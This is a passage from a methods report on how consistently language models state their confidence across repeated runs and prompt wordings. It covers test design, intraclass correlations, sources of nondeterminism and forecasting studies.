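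No single interval solves all of these problems, but one option is to use two, as Condon discusses in a tutorial on reliability. Comparing an immediate retest with a delayed one helps to separate lasting differences between people from differences that depend on a person's state at the time. The measurement is noisy if scores disagree within an hour. If they agree within the hour but not after a month, something about the person has probably changed.

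### Professionals judging the same case twice

How people answer questions in an experiment may be a poor guide to how professionals judge cases at work. *A review and analysis of research on the test-retest reliability of professional judgment* (Ashton, 2000) covers studies in which professionals judged identical cases on two occasions. It includes only experiments reasonably close to the professionals' everyday work. The studies fell into four areas: medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources management, and business.

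Ashton separated repeats within one session from repeats made between a few days and several months later. He called the within-session kind "internal consistency", but Wallsten and Budescu used that term for whether a person's different judgements fit together. Average reliability differed between the four areas and between the two kinds of repeat. It would therefore be risky to apply a figure from weather forecasters who saw the same chart twice in one session to doctors who see the same patient months apart.

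The studies varied so much in design and quality that Ashton drew few firm conclusions. He called knowledge of this basic property of human judgement "quite meager". *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) later brought the subject to a wider public, with examples such as a doctor or judge whose decisions depend on whether it is morning or afternoon.

Research on the "lens model" gives some idea of how much professionals' inconsistency matters. In a typical study of this kind, a judge sees several pieces of information about each case, called cues, and predicts an outcome. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, combined 31 such studies. If a small non-linear term is left out, the model splits accuracy like this:

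accuracy = knowledge × predictability of the task × consistency

Accuracy is the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes. Predictability is how well the best weighting of the cues predicts the outcome, and knowledge is how closely the judge's weighting matches that one. Consistency is how well a fixed formula based on the cues reproduces the judgements. A judge with a consistency of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.40 would reach an accuracy of 0.50 by applying the same formula every time.

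Accuracy varied widely between the studies. Thirteen executives, managers and sales staff predicted *Time* magazine's advertising sales with a correlation of 0.75. Nine psychologists and nine case managers forecast violence among prison inmates with a correlation of −0.01, which is no better than chance. One study is especially relevant here because it asked for probabilities. Nine nuclear medicine physicians estimated the chance that patients had significant coronary artery disease, and the material included 60 repeated cases. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with the results of X-rays of the arteries.

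Researchers can remove all of a judge's inconsistency by replacing the judge with a formula fitted to the judge's past decisions. In earlier meta-analyses, this usually improved accuracy only slightly. Kaufmann and colleagues found a larger benefit after correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies. The formula still reflects the judge's mistaken ideas about which cues matter, and it can't extract information that the cues don't contain. It is also an imperfect test of repeatability, because a judge who combines cues in a consistent but complicated way will appear inconsistent when fitted with a simple equation.

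### Whether a validity score repeats

So far the question has been whether people give the same probability twice. A separate question is whether the scores that researchers use to judge those probabilities are stable. If one person's confidence tracks her accuracy better than another's does today, will it still do so next week?

Psychologists often use a score called the M-ratio, which they developed because AUROC depends on how hard the task is. On a harder task, people guess more often and can't tell which guesses will turn out right. The M-ratio is based on *d′*, a standard measure of how well a person distinguishes two alternatives. It is an estimate of the *d′* that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings, divided by the person's actual *d′*. A ratio of 1 means the person's confidence reflected all the information behind the answers, and 0.5 means it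 reflected much less.

In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) tested how repeatable the M-ratio is, using data from the Confidence Database, a public collection that held 145 datasets at the time. He split each person's answers alternately into a "test" half and a "retest" half and calculated an M-ratio for each. With fewer than 400 answers in each half, the correlation between the two scores was at most 0.6. On average, a person's score in one half was no closer to their own score in the other half than to the average of everyone else in the study. The correlation rose to around 0.7 with 400 to 600 answers in each half and about 0.85 with 600 to 800.

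Difficulty also had a large effect on the correlation. In Guggenmos's simulations with 400 to 600 answers, it was around 0.8 for people who were right 80% of the time and about 0.4 for people who were right 60% of the time. He recommends at least 400 answers per person, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer but very little for a language model. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) used 10,000 or 20,000 trials per task to calculate M-ratios for GPT-5 and two other models.

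Guggenmos calls his result test-retest reliability, but he split the same data into two halves by alternating answers, so day-to-day changes such as a bad night's sleep would have affected both halves equally. Rahnev (2025) makes this point in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* and compares split-half and test-retest reliability. When he split one set of answers into odd and even trials, the M-ratios from the two halves had a correlation of 0.85 with only 100 trials. This is much higher than Guggenmos found, which Rahnev attributes to using large datasets and analysing one condition at a time.

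Rahnev then used a dataset in which 70 people did the same task on six days. The intraclass correlation, which here compares variation between people with variation between days, was 0.23 for an M-ratio from 100 trials and 0.42 for one from 400. It was higher for AUROC, at 0.73 with 400 trials, but some or all of that stability may have come from people's skill at the task, which was itself stable and affects AUROC. Only one dataset was suitable for this comparison, so Rahnev wants to see it replicated. He adds that a low correlation matters mainly for comparisons between people, because the intraclass correlation also falls when people have similar scores.

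Average confidence was far more stable than any of these scores, with an intraclass correlation above 0.86 even when Rahnev used only 50 trials. People who were generally confident on one day were generally confident on the others, but measurements of how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones were much less consistent.

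## How to run a repeat test on a language model

Retesting a language model avoids the memory and practice effects that occur when people are retested, as long as each repetition starts in a blank conversation. A researcher can also repeat the question hundreds of times in an afternoon, but has to make sure that every repetition goes to the same model and know what could still change the confidence it states.

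### Fixing the assessor

Providers change the model behind a product or model family name, so the name alone does not identify which model was tested. Lin cites evidence that the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 performed very differently on several tasks, and recommends choosing a dated version and recording when each run took place.

Researchers also have to keep the same system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's question), the same temperature, and the same value for any setting that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. They can't always choose these settings. Meyer and colleagues set the temperature to 0 when they asked DeepSeek Flash for its confidence, but the service they used for Claude Sonnet 5 didn't let them set one, so they used the provider's default.

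A model that can search the web may find different pages on each run, and those pages may justify a different stated confidence. It is simpler to turn search off unless the test is meant to cover the model and its search tool together.

The researcher must also choose between a chat website and an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send questions to the model directly. Lin recommends the API for reliability tests because chat websites usually hide the exact version and settings and may add features such as memory. But most people use the chat website, and results from one may not carry over to the other.

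Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families through both the API and the chat interface. They asked each question five times by each route and counted how often two runs were both right or both wrong. This agreement averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the chat interface. The gap was widest for GPT-5.4 Thinking (96.5% through the API, 90.9% through chat) and narrowest for Claude Opus 4.6 (98.4% and 97.8%).

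These percentages describe answers, not stated confidence. Part of the gap may also reflect accuracy, which was 3.4 points lower through the chat interface. If a system has a 95% chance of getting any question right on each run, two runs will agree 90.5% of the time. If that chance falls to 90%, they will agree 82% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat results through the API. For the models whose chat system prompts were in circulation, adding those prompts lowered agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat figure, but a gap in accuracy remained. They could not confirm that the API and the chat interface used the same version of each model, so the cause remains uncertain. A test of how stable confidence is for chat users should therefore use the chat interface.

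### Starting each occasion afresh

For reliability tests, Lin suggests giving the model a whole questionnaire in one session and repeating it in independent sessions. This makes sense for a personality scale, where the score combines many items. For stated confidence, giving each question its own conversation is safer, since a model that has just said 90% nine times might be more likely to say it a tenth time.

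Some products carry information from one conversation to another, so a new chat window may not be enough to keep trials separate. Wang and colleagues turned off chat history and memory, and used a new browser profile for each trial so that no stored data would carry over.

Some research software caches a model's reply and returns it whenever the same question comes up. The retest would then look perfectly reliable even though the model had answered only once. Lin suggests turning this caching off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Turning it off is better where possible, since an identifier makes the prompts slightly different. Providers often cache the processed form of a prompt to save time, but this is harmless because the model still writes a new reply.

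### Why the figure can still change

Even with a fixed assessor and a fresh conversation, the model may state a different figure, mainly because of sampling. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "90" has a probability of 60% and "80" has 40%, the model will output "90" in about six runs out of ten and "80" in the rest.

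The probabilities themselves can also change slightly, because computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 as 1.00 if it works from left to right, because it rounds away each 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01.

Providers usually process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on which other requests are in its batch (*LLM-42*, 2026). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an argument from researchers at Thinking Machines Lab that rounding only partly explains this variation. The calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users still see variation because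 their requests land in different batches.

These numerical effects are small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured them in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On competition maths problems, the probability of the most likely token had a standard deviation of about 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points when the models used BF16, a common format for storing numbers. The variation was roughly five to eleven times smaller with FP16, a format that keeps more digits.

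Such a small change matters only when two tokens are almost tied. But as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, once one token changes, all the text after it can change too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that models are less sensitive to these effects when their token probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and that short answers are less affected because they contain fewer tokens. Numerical effects should therefore change a confidence figure less when it is the whole reply than when it follows a page of reasoning.

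The last source of change is a model update that the provider doesn't announce. A researcher can reduce this risk by finishing all the runs within a short time. Repeating the test a month later would help show whether the model has changed.

### Why matching answers at temperature 0 prove little

At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, which removes sampling. The output can still vary for the numerical reasons above. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that even at this setting, the same prompt may produce different text when it is run alone than when it is run in a batch.

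When the output does match, it may reveal very little about the reliability of the stated confidence. For example, a model might assign a probability of 55% to "90" and 45% to "70" as its confidence in some answer. At temperature 0, its stated confidence would be 90% every time, barring numerical effects, so a hundred runs would give no more information than one. At temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, two runs would differ by 20 points about half the time. Fixing the seed of the random number generator has the same drawback as temperature 0, because the computer then repeats the same "random" choices.

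If a company always runs its model at temperature 0, perfect repetition is a real and useful property of its system. But it does not show that the model strongly favoured 90% over 70%, and a small change in the question's wording might make it answer 70% instead. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing of models, recommend considering both fixed settings and settings that let answers vary, since fixed output is easier to reproduce but can hide the range of a model's behaviour.

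### Holding the answer fixed or asking for a new one

The researcher has to decide whether to repeat only the confidence question, with the answer held fixed, or the whole exchange, with a new answer on every run.

A repeat test that holds the answer fixed measures how consistently the model judges one claim. Every confidence figure refers to the same event, so the square-root limit on validity applies as usual. The wording of the prompt matters because the model might treat its own answers differently from other people's. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, for example, tells the model that it gave the answer earlier but leaves out any earlier confidence figure.

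A model's confidence may also differ between when it answers and when it judges a finished answer. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek's calibration error was 0.029 when it gave its confidence along with the answer and 0.133 when it judged the same answer afterwards. Testing confidence in one of these settings therefore can't establish its reliability in the other.

Asking for a new answer each time is closer to what users experience, but it mixes two kinds of change. Suppose a model answers the Suez Canal question five times, as follows.

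| Run | Answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1869 | 90% |
| 2 | 1869 | 85% |
| 3 | 1859 | 40% |
| 4 | 1869 | 95% |
| 5 | 1869 | 90% |

Stated confidence differs by an average of 23 points across all ten pairs of runs, but by only 5 points across the six pairs in which both answers are 1869. Most of the variation comes from run 3, where the model gave a wrong answer and stated low confidence in it. As the earlier example of changing answers showed, this kind of variation can be a sign of good discrimination.

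A researcher who lets the model answer each question anew on every run should report the difference in stated confidence for all pairs of runs and for the pairs with matching answers. The matching pairs are a biased sample because few of them come from questions on which the model keeps changing its answer, and its confidence is probably least stable on those questions. Holding the answer fixed across runs avoids this bias because every question then contributes equally.

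### The intraclass correlation

Once the figures are in, the usual summary is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the reliability ratio of classical test theory, with the variance between runs as the error:

ICC = variance between questions ÷ (variance between questions + variance between runs)

Liu, Hong and Tong (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give the standard way to estimate it from data. For *k* runs of each question:

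ICC = (MSB − MSW) ÷ (MSB + (*k* − 1) × MSW)

MSB, the mean square between questions, measures how far each question's average confidence lies from the overall average. MSW, the mean square within questions, measures how far the individual stated confidences lie from their own question's average. The one-way version of the ICC is calculated from these two values. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls if the model states higher confidence on every question in the second run.

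Two invented models show how it works. Each answers four questions twice, and the table gives its confidence on the first and second runs.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95%, 90% | 80%, 90% | 60%, 70% | 50%, 45% |
| Model B | 95%, 90% | 85%, 95% | 85%, 95% | 95%, 90% |

Both models' figures change by 5, 10, 10 and 5 points between runs, an average of 7.5. For each model, the squared distances of the figures from their question averages add up to 125. Dividing by four (one per question, since there are two runs) gives both models an MSW of 31.25.

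Model A's averages for the four questions are 92.5, 85, 65 and 47.5, and the overall average is 72.5. The squared distances from the overall average add up to 1,237.5. Multiplying by two (the number of runs) and dividing by three (one less than the number of questions) gives an MSB of 825. The ICC is (825 − 31.25) ÷ (825 + 31.25), or about 0.93.

Model B's question averages are 92.5, 90, 90 and 92.5, so its MSB is only 4.17. Its ICC is (4.17 − 31.25) ÷ (4.17 + 31.25), or about −0.76. A share of variance can't be negative, but its estimate can be when the question averages differ by less than we would expect from random error alone. Researchers usually treat a negative estimate as zero.

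Model A therefore appears to have excellent reliability and model B none, although their figures moved by exactly the same amounts. The results differ because model A uses a much wider range of confidence. This difference is useful to know, because random changes of this size will rarely reverse the order of model A's questions but will often reverse the order of model B's, even though the two models' figures are equally steady.

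Many users care more about a decision, such as whether to check an answer, than about how the questions rank by confidence. The next table also gives the number of questions on which a model's confidence was below a threshold on one run and at or above it on the other.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ICC | 0.93 | −0.76, read as 0 |
| Average absolute difference | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
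| Range of stated confidence | 45% to 95% | 85% to 95% |
| Decisions that change at a 65% threshold | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Decisions that change at an 80% threshold | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Decisions that change at a 90% threshold | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

A user who checks every answer below 80% would make the same decisions on both runs with either model. With a threshold of 90%, the user would change twice as many decisions with model B as with model A, and with a threshold of 65%, the user would change decisions only with model A. The ICC doesn't show any of this, so a report should also give the average absolute difference, the spread of the figures and the share of decisions that change at the threshold people will use.

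The ICC is undefined for a model that always says 95%, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. If the model answered four questions twice and said 90% just once, the ICC would be exactly zero, even though the other seven figures were identical. Saturated models can come close to this pattern, and the absolute difference and the number of distinct values are much more informative for them than the ICC.

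### A critique from research on model judges

The ICC's dependence on the questions is part of a wider problem with borrowing statistics from classical test theory. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) studied this problem in models that mark answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists of ten points. Having constructed the answers, Zhu knew the correct verdict on every point.

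One of the borrowed statistics is KR-20, which measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A researcher who used KR-20 to measure the judge's reliability would have scored a perfect judge almost the same as this one, which got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. The close match was partly luck, because the model's errors happened to cluster in a way that raised KR-20. But in simulations that held the error rate at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

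KR-20 uses a single run, so this result doesn't apply directly to an ICC from repeated runs. But Zhu also objects to repeated runs. In a small pilot, the judge gave the same scores both times, which produced a coefficient of 1.000. A bad judge that repeated its scores would get the same coefficient. Repeating one prompt measures only sampling noise, not the effect of the prompt's wording. Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge itself requires either correct answers to compare its scores with or a test that varies the wording.

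The objection matters most when users will write their own prompts, and least when a company has settled on one.

### Separating question, run and wording

To measure the effect of wording, a researcher can ask every question in several wordings and repeat each wording several times. The total variance then splits into four parts. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Source | Variance | What it means |
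|---|---|---|
| Question | 200 | Stated confidence is higher on some questions than on others |
| Wording | 20 | Some wordings raise confidence on every question |
| Question and wording together | 50 | A wording raises confidence on some questions but not others |
| Run | 30 | Confidence changes when nothing else does |

A researcher who used only one wording could not tell the first part from the third, because both would look like stable differences between questions. The ICC would be 250 ÷ 280, or about 0.89. If each occasion used a different wording, only the 200 would be stable, and the ICC would be 200 ÷ 300, or about 0.67. Both values are correct for the same model, but the higher one applies only to people who use the researcher's exact wording.

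The split also shows how best to use extra runs. Averaging five runs of one wording would reduce only the last part, from 30 to 6, and raise reliability from 0.67 to about 0.72. Averaging one run of each of five wordings would use the same number of runs, but it would divide the last three parts by five and raise reliability to about 0.91.

Researchers estimate these parts with a mixed-effects model, a type of regression that treats questions, wordings and sessions as samples from larger groups. Lin gives a few lines of code for a version with questions and sessions, which researchers could extend to include wording.

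### How many questions, runs and wordings

An ICC from four questions is very imprecise. Using Liu and colleagues' formula, the confidence interval for model A's ICC runs from 0.38 to 0.99, although the formula assumes a large sample. Researchers often leave such intervals out. Of eleven brain-imaging articles that drew conclusions from ICCs, Liu and colleagues judged that only two had done so in a clearly valid way.

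The same formula helps researchers decide how to use a fixed number of replies. The next table shows the expected 95% interval for a true ICC of 0.70 with 500 replies in total.

| Questions | Runs of each | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 0.56 to 0.81 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.62 to 0.77 |
| 250 | 2 | 0.63 to 0.76 |

Adding questions helps more than adding runs per question, although the gain is small beyond 100 questions. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, reach the same conclusion about measuring a model's average accuracy. They calculate that, for typical amounts of variation, 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 runs each.

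They also recommend 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex ones, because their ICC estimates kept changing until then. On the hardest tasks they set GPT-4o, for example, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Much of this fall probably comes from their formula, which takes the variance of the question averages as the variance between questions. Those averages still contain some noise from the runs, and with few runs they contain a lot. Working back from the values in the paper, this effect alone would give an ICC of about 0.40 with four runs and 0.35 with eight, close to the 0.38 and 0.34 that Mustahsan and colleagues report. The formula with MSB and MSW subtracts this noise, so a test that uses it should not need 32 runs for this reason. (Their formula would also have given model B an ICC of 0.06 and not a negative one.)

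A researcher who wants a precise average for a single question needs many runs. Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, or continuing until the average reaches a chosen precision. Models A and B have a run-to-run standard deviation of about 5.6 points, so estimating each model's average confidence on one question to within 2 points either way would take about 30 runs.

Three wordings are too few to estimate the variance due to wording precisely. Zhu simulated studies with 210 answers and three wordings, and found that the estimates of this variance were right on average but had a standard deviation as large as the variance itself. In one scenario, the reliability coefficient for a single wording averaged 0.87, but the middle 90% of studies ranged from about 0.67 to 0.99. As a rough guide, the relative error in a variance estimated from *w* wordings is √(2 ÷ (*w* − 1)), which is 100% with three wordings,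 50% with nine and 25% with 33. Adding questions doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't increase the number of wordings.

### One individual or a population

So far, this report has treated the model as a single assessor and counted any change in its figures due to wording as error. Some researchers instead treat one model as a population in which different prompts produce different "respondents", an approach that Ye and colleagues describe. For example, a researcher might tell the model to answer as a cautious doctor and then as an enthusiastic student, and treat the two sets of replies as if they came from two people.

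The same model can seem reliable or unreliable depending on whether a researcher treats it as one individual or as a population, because reliability means something different in each case. If the "doctor" states 70% confidence in an answer and the "student" states 95%, the first view treats the 25-point gap as inconsistency. The second treats it as a difference between two respondents, which is no more a fault than a difference between two people. A researcher who takes the second view would instead check whether each respondent is consistent across related questions, often using Cronbach's alpha, a relative of KR-20. Ye and colleagues report that models often score above 0.8 on this statistic in multiple-choice personality tests, yet have low parallel-forms reliability because they are sensitive to wording.

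The population view is useful in personality research, where many methods, such as factor analysis, need differences between respondents. But Lin warns that replies from one model are not independent, and that treating them as if they came from separate people makes chance findings look significant. Lin also cites a study in which models failed to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of people's errors to cancel out when their guesses are averaged, because the simulated people's errors were not independent.

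The individual view usually fits stated confidence better, because someone deciding whether to check an answer is relying on one model and needs to know whether the confidence it states would change on another run or with another wording. The population view becomes more relevant when one model serves many products, each with its own system prompt. Even then, the prompts should come from real products, because the spread among invented characters depends on which characters the researcher invents.

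## How far stated confidence moves between runs and between wordings

### Identical prompts

When a researcher asks each question only once, one or two replies can determine the result. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 questions in six areas, including learning, attention and comparing magnitudes. After each answer, the model said whether it would keep or withdraw it, and whether it would bet on being right. Cacioli measured how much more often each model withdrew its wrong answers than its right ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference ranged from 8 percentage points on learning to 93 on magnitudes.

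Sonnet answered 97.7% of the 88 magnitude questions correctly, so it made only two mistakes. A difference of 93 points means it withdrew both wrong answers. If it had kept one of them on a second run, the difference would have fallen to about 43 points. Cacioli gave each question once, accepts that noise may explain some of the differences between areas, and lists test-retest reliability among the planned extensions. The battery relies mainly on yes-or-no choices, so repeating it would test the reliability of a coarser measure than a stated percentage.

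In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could predict how chief financial officers (CFOs) would answer a quarterly survey. For each of 6,075 real responses from 2002 to 2025, they gave the model a description of the CFO's company and a cut-off date, then asked it to rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100, answering as that CFO would. They ran every prompt three times.

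About 96% of the variance in stated confidence was between cases and 4% was between runs of the same prompt, which is an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.958. The standard deviation across runs of the same prompt averaged 2.2 points. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.985 for the mean of three runs.

Optimism about the economy is different from confidence in an answer, although the model gives both as a number from 0 to 100. The result may also make the model look more consistent than it is, because many of the prompts contained strong hints. If a CFO had taken part before, the prompt listed that person's earlier ratings and the model's earlier forecasts for them, and told the model to weight the person's ratings heavily. Three runs that start from the same past ratings will tend to produce similar numbers.

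Without this history, the model gave most CFOs in a given quarter nearly the same score. The spread of its scores was only 26% of that among the real CFOs, compared with 90% when it had the history. The ICC for these newcomers was probably much lower, because their scores differed so little from one another. The published figures imply a run-to-run standard deviation of about 3.4 points over the whole sample. If the newcomers' scores varied as much between runs, their ICC within a quarter would be only about 0.57.

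The 3.4-point figure is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large movements. It is well above the average of 2.2, so some prompts probably moved much more than others, which an average can hide. Someone who relies on a single figure would want to know which prompts those were.

The test also provides little evidence about longer intervals, because all the results came from one set of runs that began on 21 April 2026. Graham and colleagues warn that the same prompts will probably produce different numbers later, because the provider may have updated the model.

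The model's scores were highly reliable but did not agree closely with the CFOs' real ratings. They explained 27% of the variation in those ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.52. With a reliability of 0.985, the correlation could have been as high as 0.99, the square root of 0.985, so random variation between runs explains almost none of the shortfall.

### What averaging gains

Forecasting studies come closer to stated confidence, because the model gives a probability and the event later happens or doesn't. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of future events in areas such as politics, sport and economics. They ran it ten times on each question. One run had a Brier score of 0.152, and the average of ten runs scored 0.142, an improvement of 6.6%.

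This improvement reveals how much the forecasts moved. Random error worsens the expected Brier score by its own variance, and averaging *k* independent runs leaves only 1/*k* of that variance. Therefore:

fall in Brier score = (1 − 1/*k*) × variance between runs

With ten runs, a fall of 0.00996 implies a variance of about 0.011 and a standard deviation of about 10.5 percentage points. If the errors were normally distributed with the same spread on every question, two runs of the same question would differ by 12 points on average. Each run searched separately, so some of this variation probably came from finding different pages. More runs would have lowered the score very little, since even an unlimited number would have brought it only to about 0.141.

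Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found a smaller gain from averaging with a system in which several copies of a model research the same question separately. On one set of ForecastBench questions, a single forecast scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140, an improvement of 3.6%. The same calculation gives a standard deviation between runs of about 7 points. (Elsewhere they report an unaveraged score of 0.1199, which would make it about 8 points.) They attribute the variation to the model's randomness and to runs that miss a key piece of information or rely too heavily on the wrong base rate.

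They also made 50 forecasts for each of 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market. The Brier score fell sharply between one forecast and five, but only modestly between five and fifteen. The formula predicts this pattern, because averaging five runs removes 80% of the variance between runs, averaging ten removes 90%, and averaging fifteen removes 93%.

A simple average was hard to beat. The median of ten forecasts scored 0.1138, about the same as the mean. Alur and colleagues got worse scores when they asked a model to pick the best of the ten (0.1191) or to read all ten and write its own forecast (0.1168). They found that models tended to give too much weight to outlying opinions. The only supervising model that beat the average, with 0.1125, could run new searches to settle disagreements between the forecasts, so it added information as well as removing noise.

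Averaging did not correct the system's tendency to give forecasts too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues corrected this with a fixed formula that moves every forecast away from 50%, which improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging ten runs gave. But when Yuan and colleagues applied the same formula to their GPT-5.1 forecasts, the Brier score became 1.7% worse. Averaging should help any forecaster whose runs vary independently, but a correction for systematic error has to suit the particular forecaster.

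Yuan and colleagues' own method, which trains a second model to reconcile related forecasts, improved the Brier score by 9.3%. This was not statistically significantly different from the 6.6% improvement from averaging.

### Why a small share of noise can still matter

Averaging can still be useful when the ICC is 0.96. Forecasts for different events can reasonably range from 3% to 95%, and this spread makes the noise a small share of the total variance without reducing the error it adds to each forecast.

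The next table assumes that a model's stable forecasts have a standard deviation of 30 points across questions. That figure is invented, but the run-to-run movements come from the three studies. The first row treats the CFO scores as if they were probabilities.

| Source of the run-to-run figure | Run-to-run standard deviation | ICC | Fall in Brier score from averaging ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
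| Graham and colleagues | 3.4 points | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Alur and colleagues | 6.8 points | 0.95 | 0.004 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10.5 points | 0.89 | 0.010 |

In the middle row, only 5% of the variance is noise, yet removing most of it would account for the whole improvement in Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. Even a very good forecaster's Brier score consists largely of uncertainty that nobody could have removed, so the possible improvements are small and one of 0.004 is less trivial than it sounds.

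When the ICC is 0.95, averaging ten runs would raise the correlation between confidence and outcomes by only about 2%, so it would be little help to someone who just wants to rank questions by confidence.

### Two forecasters with different errors

Models can reach almost the same Brier score through different strengths. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to forecast news events. The versions differed only in the scoring rule used to reward them during training. Each version then forecast 965 new questions five times at a temperature of 1.

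The researchers divided each version's improvement over the untrained model into three parts: bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is variation in the forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is variation unrelated to them. They estimated the parts with a statistical model, so the parts add up to the improvement implied by that model, which differs slightly from the observed improvement.

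The version trained on the Brier score scored 0.1648, and the version trained on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, scored 0.1653. The untrained model scored 0.1861 (lower is better). The Brier version improved mostly through better information and hardly at all through lower noise. Lower noise contributed much more to the logarithmic version's improvement, and that version was almost certainly less noisy than each of the other four trained versions. Two of the five trained versions were noisier than the untrained model but still scored better because they had improved in bias and information.

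Turtel and colleagues point out that a noisy forecaster with little bias may suit a user who can average repeated forecasts, while a steadier one may suit a user who acts on each forecast. They trained most versions only once, so chance could explain some of the differences, but the contrast between the Brier and logarithmic versions persisted when they repeated the training with three random seeds.

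Their "noise" includes more than the variation between runs, however. Suppose a model adds 20 points to its forecast whenever a question mentions tariffs, and tariffs have no bearing on what happens. They would count this variation as noise because it is unrelated to the outcomes, but it would recur on every run, so a repeat test would not detect it. The results alone therefore cannot show which version would give the most similar figures when asked again.

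### Changing the scale

So far, every repeat has used the same prompt. Parallel-forms reliability is how consistent the stated confidence stays when the prompt changes. The simplest change is to the scale on which the model states its confidence.

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) begins by examining how models use the ordinary 0–100 scale. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent confidence figures made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini gave 100 on 68% of the questions, GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and the two Llama 4 models most often gave 90. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible whole numbers.

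Crowding of this kind makes exact agreement between two runs a poor sign of reliability. If Gemini drew its figures at random from its usual mix, regardless of the question, both runs would give 100 on about 47% of the questions (0.684 × 0.684). So if half of a model's figures matched exactly on a retest, chance could account for nearly all of the agreement.

Dai and Wang then asked for confidence on five scales, all starting at 0. They compared the scales using the M-ratio, which estimates how much of the information behind a model's answers also shows up in its confidence. The next table gives the results for four of the models.

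| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The 0 to 20 scale did best for every model, including a seventh added as a check. This scale restricts the models' answers very little. It has 21 whole numbers, as many as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100, and GPT-5.2 already gave a multiple of five in 94% of its replies on the 0 to 100 scale.

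Dai and Wang collected most of the replies at a temperature of 0, but they also tested two of the models at 0.3 and 1. The advantage of the shorter scale stayed at 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for Llama 4 Maverick. Telling GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster also made almost no difference.

Dai and Wang's method leaves some doubt about the size of the advantage. To calculate the M-ratio, they divided each model's replies into high and low confidence at a fixed cutoff, either 90% or 95% of the way up the scale. Only 10 is above the 90% cutoff on a scale of 0 to 10, while 19 and 20 are above it on a scale of 0 to 20, and 91 to 100 on a scale of 0 to 100. The figure a model gives most often can therefore count as high confidence on one scale and low confidence on another. They leave an analysis that uses the whole range of confidence to future work.

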